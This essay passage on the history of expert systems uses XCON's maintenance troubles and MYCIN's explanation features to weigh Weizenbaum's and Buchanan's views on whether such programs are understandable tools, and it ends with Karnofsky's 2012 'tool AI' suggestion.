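Halpern's description works less well for a whole rule base. Each rule may record somebody's thinking, but nobody had worked out what thousands of rules would do together. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted by the blogger Natalie, Weizenbaum wrote that "Understanding something always means understanding it at a certain level." XCON's developers understood their own rules, and often the subtask each rule belonged to, but they did not understand the effects of every change.

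This is the most serious objection to the saying, and XCON is a particularly useful example because its surprises had a simple cause. Wiener's checkers program could surprise its author because it learned. A lecture slide on Weizenbaum's argument, from the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. But Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, whereas XCON did not learn and seldom had to try alternatives, except when arranging certain circuit boards. XCON surprised its maintainers simply because it had many rules, and each could change the facts that others depended on.

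A defender could reply that the results were foreseeable in principle, since someone with the rules, the order and the conflict resolution strategy could work through the run on paper. If each firing took five minutes, a typical order with 800 firings would take about 67 hours, or more than eight working days. Wiener had already granted that people could eventually understand a machine, but objected that this might take too long to be useful. It would plainly take too long for a maintainer with about 60 changed rules a week.

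The objection also has limits. Digital could not always predict what XCON would do, but it could stop the program, correct it and run it again. XCON's mistakes mostly caused factory delays. The program's history shows that people can write every part of a program without knowing what it will do, but not that such a program is dangerous.

### Expert systems in the argument over AI as a tool

People who built expert systems often described them as tools. Bruce Buchanan of the MYCIN group did so in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), where he wrote that people can misuse any useful tool, and that computers are especially risky because they are versatile and complex. He conceded that programs were hard to understand and called this "a great shortcoming". He also thought AI researchers should have promised programs that would complement human problem solvers,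 not replace them.

Buchanan thought a program could be unsafe even if it was only a tool. He wanted managers to understand the basis of its decisions and to be able and willing to override it. He thought a program would be less dangerous if it could show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, and he asked how it could give a manager enough information to accept responsibility for its output. The review does not mention MYCIN, but MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were an attempt to meet this standard.

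Ten years later, Bobrow and colleagues called XCON a tool that amplified the abilities of Digital's technical editors, the staff who checked orders. The editors produced more and were happier because XCON did the repetitive work. Bobrow and colleagues also described Pride, a Xerox program for designing the paper paths in copiers, as a designer's assistant rather than an automated designer. Its builders chose this role because they expected that some design knowledge would always be missing.

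Bobrow and colleagues also reported that XCON was still expensive to maintain, even though rules were supposed to make its knowledge easier to manage. They judged that the savings easily justified the expense, and did not take it as a reason to doubt that XCON was a tool.

When expert systems made mistakes, their builders tended to compare them to people. Digital nearly cancelled XCON three times, partly because managers expected an instant expert. Bobrow and colleagues replied that even a well-trained new employee has to keep learning. At a 1984 panel, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), XCON's builder John McDermott argued that users should expect mistakes from expert systems because human experts make them too. This advice was sensible, but it fits awkwardly with the idea that an expert system is a tool that does only what people tell it to do.

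The journalist Mitchell Waldrop told the same panel that the public's fears about computers were as strong as its hopes. He had met people who worried about surveillance, losing their jobs, and becoming cogs in a vast machine. He used the name "Frankenstein Anxiety" for the fear of being replaced, not for the fear of a program escaping its makers' control. He urged researchers to take the public's fears seriously and think about how to address them.

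Few people seem to have used the maintenance troubles of expert systems as an argument against the tool view. Weizenbaum and Rosenberg made the general argument about incomprehensible programs, but they wrote too early to cite XCON's later troubles. Rosenberg finished her thesis in January 1980, the month XCON went into regular use. By the time XCON's maintenance had become a well-known problem, most of the people writing about it were software researchers. Soloway and colleagues, and later Yen and colleagues, discussed it to assess or promote better ways of writing rules.

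The argument over tools returned in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which calculates a route and leaves the user to decide whether to take it. MYCIN had offered its advice in much the same way. XCON's maintainers, however, had to decide whether to change the program itself, and they often could not predict what a change would do.
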